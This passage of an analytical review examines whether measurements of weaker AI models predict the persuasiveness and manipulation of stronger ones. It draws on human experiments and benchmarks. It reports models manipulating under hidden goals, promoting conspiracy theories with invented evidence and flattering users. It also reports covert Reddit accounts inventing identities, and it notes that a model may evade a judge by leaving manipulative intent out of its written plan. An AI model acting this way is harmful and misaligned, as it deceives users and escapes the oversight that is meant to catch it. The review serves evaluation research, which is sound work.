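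The ranking also depended on the prompt. In November, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points when models were simply instructed to persuade, but last with 11.0 when they were instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the exact places are uncertain, but a test with only one prompt could easily have misidentified the most persuasive model.

### The contest with expert persuaders

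By mid-2025 the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible standardised difference of 0.02 between models and humans. Results varied widely between studies. Most of the human persuaders were not experts, but *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had found that GPT-4's written messages rivalled those of professionals.

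In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants, they compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled people. They found the best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also tested 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

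| Persuader | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance. The researchers assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments, and none had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average.

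The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held it to similar reply lengths and speeds (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers attribute most of the lead to the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation.

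In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

### Would the older curves have foreseen this?

A forecaster using the single-message study would probably have expected AI to stay about as persuasive as people. None of its 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, and the study suggested that persuasiveness would grow little further. It limited this conclusion to static messages, so the contest doesn't refute it. But most concern about AI persuasion is about chatbots, and a forecaster who applied the conclusion to them would have been badly wrong.

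The conversation curve predicted more accurately. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 10.6 points for frontier models in 2025 and predicted 12.2 for models with ten times the compute. The AI systems in the contest averaged about 13. This agreement is partly luck, because the contest's models had new post-training and unknown amounts of compute, and they all used the prompt that had worked best in 2025, which added 2.29 points over a basic instruction. They also included a version of GPT-4o, so the average does not describe only newer models. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the 2025 study scored 15.9 points, so a forecast based on them instead of the curve would have been too high.

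The curve could not show when AI would overtake experts, because nobody had measured experts in the same setting. If the debaters' 8.3 points can be compared with the results of the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.76, had already passed them more than a year before the contest was published. The participants, issues and control groups differed, so this is only suggestive. But it illustrates how incremental testing, whatever the shape of the curve, can miss a model crossing an important threshold if nobody knows where the threshold is.

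The 2025 paper predicted the result from how persuasion works rather than by extrapolating the curve. It argued that if persuasion depends on supplying many facts quickly, AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, since no person can write that fast. The slowed-down condition later supported this reasoning, which was more informative here than a forecast based on how fast persuasion had been growing.

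Neither approach would have predicted the donation result, because all of the curves describe stated opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A developer worried that customers will open the wrong account needs to measure whether they open it.

### From the laboratory to the world

These experiments measure the efficacy of models that had instructions to persuade, so a steeper curve need not mean more manipulation.

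The experiments also measure people in unusual circumstances. Participants were paid volunteers who talked in text with a stranger, usually for 9 to 14 minutes. Most people would not give a chatbot that much attention on immigration policy. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (*AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没*, 2026), summarising a news feature in *Science*, only 73 out of 8,000 people in one real-world setting were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand, but it helps illustrate how much take-up matters. If 0.9% of people have the conversation and each moves by 13 points, average opinion across the whole group moves by 0.12 points. Making the model 3.5 points more persuasive would add 0.03 points, while doubling the number of people who talk to it would add 0.12.

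The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to 10 months after the contest, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If every model's effect faded by the same proportion as the contest AI's, a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute would shrink to about 0.2. No one has tested whether repeated conversations would prevent the effect from fading.

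In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the laboratory results but argues that they have not translated into real-world persuasion. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were as powerful as the experiments imply, one would expect to see the results. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks turning persuasive ability into meaningful influence may be hard.

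Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and capturing attention, and rates current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch trusts the apparent lack of real-world impact more than the experiments, and doubts that we can learn much about ordinary donations from people giving away a fraction of a pound.

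Linch also gives a reason to think that experiments understate what models can do. In OpenAI's tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich later ran GPT-4o covertly on the forum, and its accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The gap is hard to interpret because the first figure is based on ratings and the second on changed minds. But the covert accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which an ethics board would rarely allow in an experiment. If this kind of deceit is effective, the published curves leave out some of the most important forms of manipulation.

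Tadepalli's argument is fairly strong evidence that persuasive chatbots have not yet transformed politics, but weaker evidence that the laboratory measurements are wrong, since low take-up and fading effects could hide a real difference between models. Take-up is also a much smaller obstacle for the savings adviser, whose users have all come for advice, than for a chatbot that argues about immigration, which few people seek out.

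## Experiments on people: do the same strategies work for different models?

A developer who could accurately forecast how far the next model will move opinions still wouldn't know how it will do so. Experiments on people suggest that strategies that work for one model also work for the next only at a very general level. Many models persuade by making a lot of factual claims, but an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so, and safeguards can remove a behaviour that an earlier model showed freely.

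### Facts compared with other strategies

In a 2025 study of UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each specified one strategy: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, showing that similar people agreed, tying the position to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing), drawing out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or borrowing techniques from parliamentary debates. The last described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

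The information instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, which named no strategy. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

The likely explanation is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76. With only eight instructions to compare, the correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect (interval 0.05 to 0.99). The estimated gain per claim is more precise, at 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38).

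Nobody randomised the number of claims, and an instruction that adds claims changes other things too. The 2026 contest with expert debaters offers some further support. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow replies, its effect fell by 4.2 points, although the conversations had about as many turns as before. But that limit reduced everything the AI wrote, not only its facts. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about half a point, which is consistent with the small and uncertain gain they made.

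The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more inaccurate claims when given the information instruction. It made over 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate, with the other instructions. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of saying more, not the reason it persuaded people. When they told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

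The accuracy of smaller models was a poor guide to that of larger ones. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were reliably more accurate, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4.5 to be very accurate. But in one experiment, over 30% of its claims were inaccurate, about the same as for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rate for GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower.

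### The same instruction with newer models

Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction word for word in their August and November 2025 experiments and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. On average, it made no difference. The table shows how far each model shifted support towards the side it argued for, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
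|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the evidence for the harm is much stronger. Each August figure has a standard error of 1.1 or 1.2 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Only GPT-4.1's fall clearly exceeds that. The November figures are even noisier.

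The result for GPT is surprising because, in the 2025 study, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained more from the information instruction than the older GPT-4o did. A tester who extrapolated from those three OpenAI models would have told GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to rely on facts, and would have underestimated both.

The two studies differ in several ways that might matter. The newer one covered only two much-debated American issues, and people may already have heard most of the facts about them. That could explain why the average benefit disappeared, but not why the instruction hurt the GPT models but not the others. Chen and colleagues think the choice of models is one likely reason. They also point out that another team's evidence that facts persuade people came from forbidding a model to use them, which may simply have made it worse at conversation.

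To look for other explanations, they had GPT-5 mini compare batches of conversations and propose what made some more persuasive, which produced ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition or phone a representative, had the strongest association with persuasion. Each additional rating point was associated with 0.38 points more movement on the five-point opinion scale. Named sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion (0.007, with an interval that includes zero), and rebutting the person's views was associated with less persuasion. GPT-5 made unusually many calls to action with the plain instruction, which might be why it did so well.

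These associations hardly changed when the comparison was limited to conversations with the same model and instruction. But the model chose its strategy during the conversation, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already agrees, or argue harder because the person doesn't.

The 2026 contest doesn't show whether facts still work best for GPT models, because every system in it had the information instruction. GPT-5.4 might have done better or worse without that instruction.

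Incremental testers therefore can't find the best instruction once and reuse it. Even the direction of its effect may differ from one model to the next. Between August and November, the direction stayed the same for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and reversed for Google's, although the Anthropic and Google changes are small enough to be noise.

### Counting manipulative cues

Most of the strategies above are legitimate, but a model can abuse them. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly, in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements in each of the UK, the US and India, and all used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

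Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour a risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it also had a hidden goal, but its instructions forbade it to deceive or invent facts. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

In the public policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The higher rate made little difference to people's views. Among those who began on the opposite side from the model, about 49% changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the control group, 31% did.

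One reason may be that a total count combines cues that are associated with opposite outcomes. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are also correlations, and they were not corrected for the number of comparisons. A model may well turn to guilt once a conversation is already going badly.

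Suppose the small savings adviser appeals to guilt in 20% of its replies, while the large one does so in 5% and tells customers in another 10% that independent comparison sites can't be trusted. The share of replies with either cue falls from 20% to 15%, but the large model could be the more effective manipulator if the pattern in the public policy studies holds for savings. A developer who tracked only the total might conclude that the problem is shrinking. It would be better to track each cue separately and measure its effect on people before deciding how much it matters.

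The counts also depend on the judge, which was a language model. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. If stronger models manipulate more subtly, more of their replies will resemble those in the harder set, and a decline in the count might partly reflect manipulation that the judge missed.

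All of this evidence comes from one model, so it doesn't directly show how cue counts compare between models. But if cue counts don't track effects when only the instructions change, there is little reason to expect them to do so when the model changes as well.

The subject of the conversation mattered more than the steering. The next table gives the share of people whose existing view moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale after they received arguments for that view from a model or a set of cards.

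| Subject | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective on investment and least effective on health, with odds ratios for explicit steering of 4.76 and 1.04. Much of that contrast comes from the cards that the control groups read. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, persuaded 58% of readers without any AI, so the model had little room to improve on them. In absolute terms, more people strengthened their view in the health conversations than in the investment ones. A tester who compared odds ratios across topics without looking at the control groups could easily misjudge where the model was most dangerous.

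Under non-explicit steering, the health conversations did worse than the cards. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. So even within one model, safeguards on one subject can make results there a misleading guide to how the model behaves on another.

Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. Results for beliefs in Britain would therefore have predicted behaviour in India poorly, even for the same model.

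### Promoting conspiracy theories

Safeguards had a much larger effect in a set of experiments on false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for or against it.

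The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by further training. This version raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points, and tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made essentially no difference to this kind of deception.

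Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced the gain in belief, to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of conversations the model didn't promote the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, it still misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. A filter that checks claims one at a time would miss most of this.

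The last experiment used four newer models that had their normal safeguards and were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. The table adds the standard GPT-4o from the earlier experiment for comparison.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
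| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Tests of GPT-4o would not have predicted the behavior of OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, refused outright in another 15.6%, and left people believing it less. Rival models of the same period went in the opposite direction, so the change wasn't common to newer models in general. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that a developer can build a very capable model that resists such instructions, and that most developers had not.

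The result measures GPT-5.2's propensity and is only weak evidence of what the model could do. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards changed almost nothing because they weren't preventing anything, but removing GPT-5.2's might change a great deal, and the experiments didn't include a version without them. Elicitation should keep developers from mistaking the −14.0 for a measure of ability.

The table gives another reason to be cautious about using counts to judge how persuasive a model is. Claude made about half as many false claims as Gemini or Grok and had the largest estimated effect on belief. Its interval (19.9 to 26.4) overlaps with both of theirs, so it may not be the most persuasive, but a ranking by false claims would have put it well below them.

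### Whether models plan around the listener

If a model persuades by methods that work on almost anyone, testers have a reasonable chance of seeing those methods in weaker models too. Strategies that depend on working out what a particular person knows and wants are harder to anticipate, because a weaker model may not be able to use them.

One general method is to sound certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Claude succeeded in steering them to the wrong answer 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the human persuaders, who earned bonuses for success. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often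 than human persuaders did, by 35% to 28%, but its lead over all questions was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Using extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" was associated with successful persuasion for both models. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, apparently because something else in its messages put people off. A tester who identified confident wording as a strategy in one model could have correctly predicted that it also worked for the other, but would have wrongly ranked DeepSeek as more persuasive by counting these words.

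Both models also lost influence as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. Claude's success at misleading fell by about 1.6 points with each question. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. A method that isn't adapted to the listener seems to become less effective when the listener can notice mistakes, and most single-conversation experiments would not detect this.

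*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested planning directly. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others through what they believe and want. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to make a target choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. At first, the target was a simple program that chose whichever proposal best fitted its values and the facts it had. Revealing every fact would lead it to choose a different proposal from the one the persuader wanted, so the persuader had to pick the right facts. In half of the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest the persuader had to ask.

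The researchers compared people with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then repeated the game with human targets, who either played an assigned role or used their own values.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeds | People succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
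| Person with own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

When the program's values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance at persuading it. o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. With the same approach, it succeeded half the time against people who played a role and whose values were hidden, even though it asked them fewer than one question every two games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same messages, would have made o3's preferred choice only 2% of the time. Part of the difference is that people volunteered what they cared about, and they may have gone along with o3 when two proposals seemed equally good to them.

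This fits the finding that many models persuade by supplying a lot of information, and the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found from telling models about the person they were talking to. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had also done worse than people when the program's values were hidden, so in this case an older model's weakness did predict a newer one's. But o3 is itself old by late 2026, and it might have failed because it had trouble with planning or with an unhelpful program, not because it couldn't understand minds.

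The visible condition, in which o3 could see what people valued, is the more worrying one for a developer. In games about people's own views, o3 succeeded 94% of the time in this condition, compared with 43% when their values were hidden. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant if the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. A model that learned to ask the right questions could find out what people value for itself, and tests on models that rarely ask would give little idea of how it would then behave. The savings adviser may not need to ask if the bank lets it see each customer's balance, spending and past questions.

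## Benchmarks: how often models of different strength manipulate

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so most comparisons of how often models manipulate come from benchmarks, which put many models through the same situations and score their responses. Recent benchmarks give conflicting results on whether stronger models manipulate more. Their results also suggest that a model's rank on one task does little to predict its rank on another. If so, a single test of a weaker model would be poor evidence about a stronger one.

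### How the tests work

A manipulation benchmark needs a situation in which manipulation would help the model, a listener to manipulate and a scoring method. The situation usually gives the model a goal that conflicts with the listener's interests, such as selling a faulty product. The listener is nearly always a fixed script or another language model, which is cheap and can't be harmed.

Manipulation is easiest to score when a benchmark's designers have the facts on record. For example, if they know a product's defects, a simple program can check the seller's answers against them. There is no set standard for how much flattery is too much, so designers usually have another language model, called an AI judge, read the conversation and rate it.

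### Do the strongest models manipulate most?

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, split equally between emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic issues and decisions near a legal or moral boundary. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. Before each reply, the model wrote a plan that the user couldn't see. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, reading both the plans and the replies, and rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150.

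Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each scored significantly higher than each of the other nine. The four are also among the five highest-scoring models on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. The fifth, GPT-5.4, ranked second on Arena but was one of the nine less manipulative models.

If manipulation were unrelated to general capability, there would be about a 1% chance that the four worst manipulators all ranked in Arena's top five (12 of the 13 models had Arena scores). The association is therefore probably real on this benchmark, but its cause is unclear. The four models' replies were about 70% longer than those of the other low-scoring models, excluding GPT-5.4. The judge was instructed to find as many strategies as possible in each turn, so longer replies gave it more text to find them in. Length can't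 be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies and was not among the four.

Yue and colleagues suggest that post-training may have separated capability from manipulation in GPT-5.4. That would fit the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, refused to promote conspiracy theories. But GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest plans of the 13 models. Many of the judge's rules depend on manipulative intent appearing in the plan, so a model that manipulated without writing down why would get a lower score.

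In a rough comparison of models from the same company, tests of older models would have been a fair guide to newer ones at OpenAI and Anthropic but falsely reassuring at Google and Alibaba. All three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, were in the less manipulative group, as were both Anthropic models. At Google and Alibaba, the older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) were in that group and the newer ones were not.

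Results from weaker models were better at predicting which strategies would be absent in stronger models. Two blunt strategies, denying the user's experiences and defending an error after the user had pointed it out, appeared in none of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but the simulated user may also have rarely caught an error for the model to defend. The most common strategies were flattery or excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral, each averaging more than 3 points out of 10.

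Models of similar capability responded differently to instructions. In a further 4,000 conversations, Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 either to respect the user's autonomy or to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards one option. Instructions to pursue an outcome raised DeepSeek's score for making the user dependent by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. Instructions to respect autonomy lowered these scores by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

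### Deception without a hidden goal

CogManip gives models a hidden goal that pushes them towards manipulation, so it can't show what they do without one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom. If Lucy can contact Brenda, and Brenda can contact Brandon, then Lucy can contact Brandon. Some puzzles had a complete chain between two people, and others had one link missing. The chains ran from 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 puzzles of each kind at each length.

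The researchers calculated two scores. In its simplest form, the one they call deceptive intention is

ρ = log [P(correct on a complete chain) / P(correct on a broken chain)]

A model that answers correctly for 90% of complete chains and 45% of broken ones scores log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), which means it tends to invent missing links. The full version of this score also uses reversed questions to cancel out any general preference for answering "yes". The other score, deceptive behaviour, is how often a model gets a broken chain wrong and then correctly answers an easier question about the same gap.

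Wu and colleagues treat high values of both as evidence of deception, because the model seems to know the fact it got wrong. But a model that lost track of a long chain, assumed it was complete and then handled a shorter one would also score high on both, without intending to mislead anyone.

Larger open models tended to score lower on both measures, but size explained only 34% of the variation in deceptive behaviour and 36% in deceptive intention. With eight open models, a relationship that strong would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Changes between versions were also inconsistent, as both scores rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 while deceptive behaviour fell from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

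The puzzle difficulty at which deception appeared was more informative. Phi-4, a fairly weak model, behaved deceptively at chains of 5 people, but stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only at 20. A developer who found deception in a small model at 5 people and then tested a large model on the same puzzles would conclude that the large model didn't deceive. Unless tests get harder as models get stronger, a falling rate of deception may only mean that the test has become too easy.

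### Sycophancy and the direction of the trend

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. Results from later studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are much less consistent.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, tested 32 such models with 40,000 questions about 2,000 photographs. Each set of questions began with a multiple-choice question whose options were all wrong. If a model chose one, the researchers checked whether it would say the question contained a mistake, then checked again with an instruction not to be sycophantic. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model admitted the mistake only after that instruction, or if it chose a wrong option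 while saying throughout that the question was faulty.

Liu and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with size in most families. The table adds their two rates together.

| Model family | Sycophancy, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (InternLM) | 17%, 16%, 58% |
| InternVL2.5 (Qwen) | 34%, 44%, 52%, 51% |
| InternVL3 | 36%, 57%, 26%, 32%, 41% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3%, 2%, 11% |
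| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 6%, 0.2%, 0.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 55%, 27%, 3% |
| Ovis2 | 6%, 43%, 57%, 29%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.2%, 48%, 40%, 58% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 86%, 74% |

The largest model was more sycophantic than the smallest in six of the nine families, but the rate did not rise at every step in any of those six. Eight families had at least three sizes. If developers had tested the two smallest models in each and predicted that the next change would go in the same direction, they would have been right in four families, which is no better than chance.

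The definition of sycophancy may also explain part of the overall rise, because a model can go along with a mistake only if it has noticed it. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model simply accepted the faulty question 93% of the time, so it almost never counted as sycophantic. The largest accepted it only 16% of the time, so far more of its responses could count as sycophantic. Choosing the least bad option while saying that the question is faulty also isn't obviously sycophantic. In a survey of 120 students, about 31% of responses fell into that category.

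Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, found the opposite trend. They had six vision-language models score how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. They called a score sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's reasoning mentioned less than 30% of the relevant details. The rate of sycophantic scores fell from 22.3% for a model with 450 million parameters to 6.0% for one with 7 billion, and its correlation with model size was −0.96.

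That correlation is very strong, but much of it comes from the smallest model. Among the other five, which range from 4 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.71, which could easily be chance with so few models. The definition also has little to do with pleasing anyone, because the models were given no user opinion to agree with.

The three studies differ on whether stronger models manipulate more or less often, but they also measure three different things. None of the newer evidence here comes from text-only models, so it is a weak basis for rejecting the 2022 result. Post-training may matter more than size, since sycophancy can appear in a capable model whose predecessors showed little of it.

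### The same models on six tasks

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether a model that manipulates a lot on one task also does so on others. They ran six models through six tasks, for a total of 13,590 scenarios.

| Task | What the model does | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself, in proportion to how much each claims to value them | How often it overstates its value by more than 10% |
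| Village | Decides how much to pay into a shared pot over eight rounds | The share of its tokens it keeps |
| Inbox | Sorts 20 emails for a manager, in some versions with hints to play down a topic | How much more often it buries important emails on that topic than on others |
| Debate | Argues for the false side in front of three AI jurors | How often the jurors move at least 10 points towards it |
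| Sales | Answers five factual questions from a buyer | The share of misleading or false answers |
| Committee | Rates four candidates, one of whom it has a private tie to | How far it favours that candidate |

On every task, the researchers varied how far the instructions permitted manipulation (from forbidding it to expressly allowing it), how much the model stood to gain, and how difficult the situation was. In the sales task, for example, the product had no defects in the easy version and several severe ones in the difficult version.

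They then ranked the models on each of the first five tasks by how much they manipulated when they had permission. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055. Four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations, and no pair had a correlation above 0.55. Debate had a correlation of −0.54 with Sales and −0.60 with Village, so the models that swayed jurors the most tended to manipulate less in those two tasks.

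With only six models, each of these correlations is very noisy. Two unrelated rankings of six items typically have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero. The average of the ten correlations is much less noisy, and would typically be about 0.14 above or below zero if the rankings were unrelated. The observed average of 0.055 is therefore consistent with models having no general tendency to manipulate, and would be hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency.

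Individual models were just as inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rate of lying in Bargaining, at 9.5%, but the highest score for burying emails when it had permission (0.72 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). Claude Opus 4.7 buried essentially none, even with permission, but lied in 11.9% of bargaining cases. GPT-5.5 lied at least 80% of the time under 29% of the bargaining conditions, yet its answers to buyers hardly changed with permission, incentive or difficulty. (The paper's technical appendix gives the identifier for GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.5, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two labels may be wrong.)

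The results probably differ partly because the tasks measure different things. In Debate, every model has to argue for the false side, so the score reflects how well it persuades, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity. In Village, a player can keep all its tokens without misleading anyone. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity didn't consistently predict efficacy even within one model, so there was little reason to expect the Debate results to match those from the other tasks.

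Research on a different safety problem supports this explanation. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked on nine established safety tests and on newly written harmful requests. Seven of the tests measured whether a model refused harmful requests, while the other two measured whether its output contained harmful language. The correlation was −0.016 with all nine tests and rose to 0.67 when the two language tests were removed. Rankings can evidently carry over between tests of the same narrow behaviour, and this may also be true of manipulation.

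The established tests also hid a trend with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the safety score on the new requests fell from 93.8% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The gap was only 1.1 points on the established tests, where almost every model scored near the maximum.

### Promises and factual claims

Zaman and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model misrepresents what it will do, or takes a manipulative action, from tasks in which it misrepresents facts. The next table shows the average size of each factor's effect on manipulation across the six models. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

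| Task | Type | Permission | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Promise or action | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Village | Promise or action | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Inbox | Promise or action | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Debate | Factual claim | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Sales | Factual claim | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| Committee | Factual claim | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

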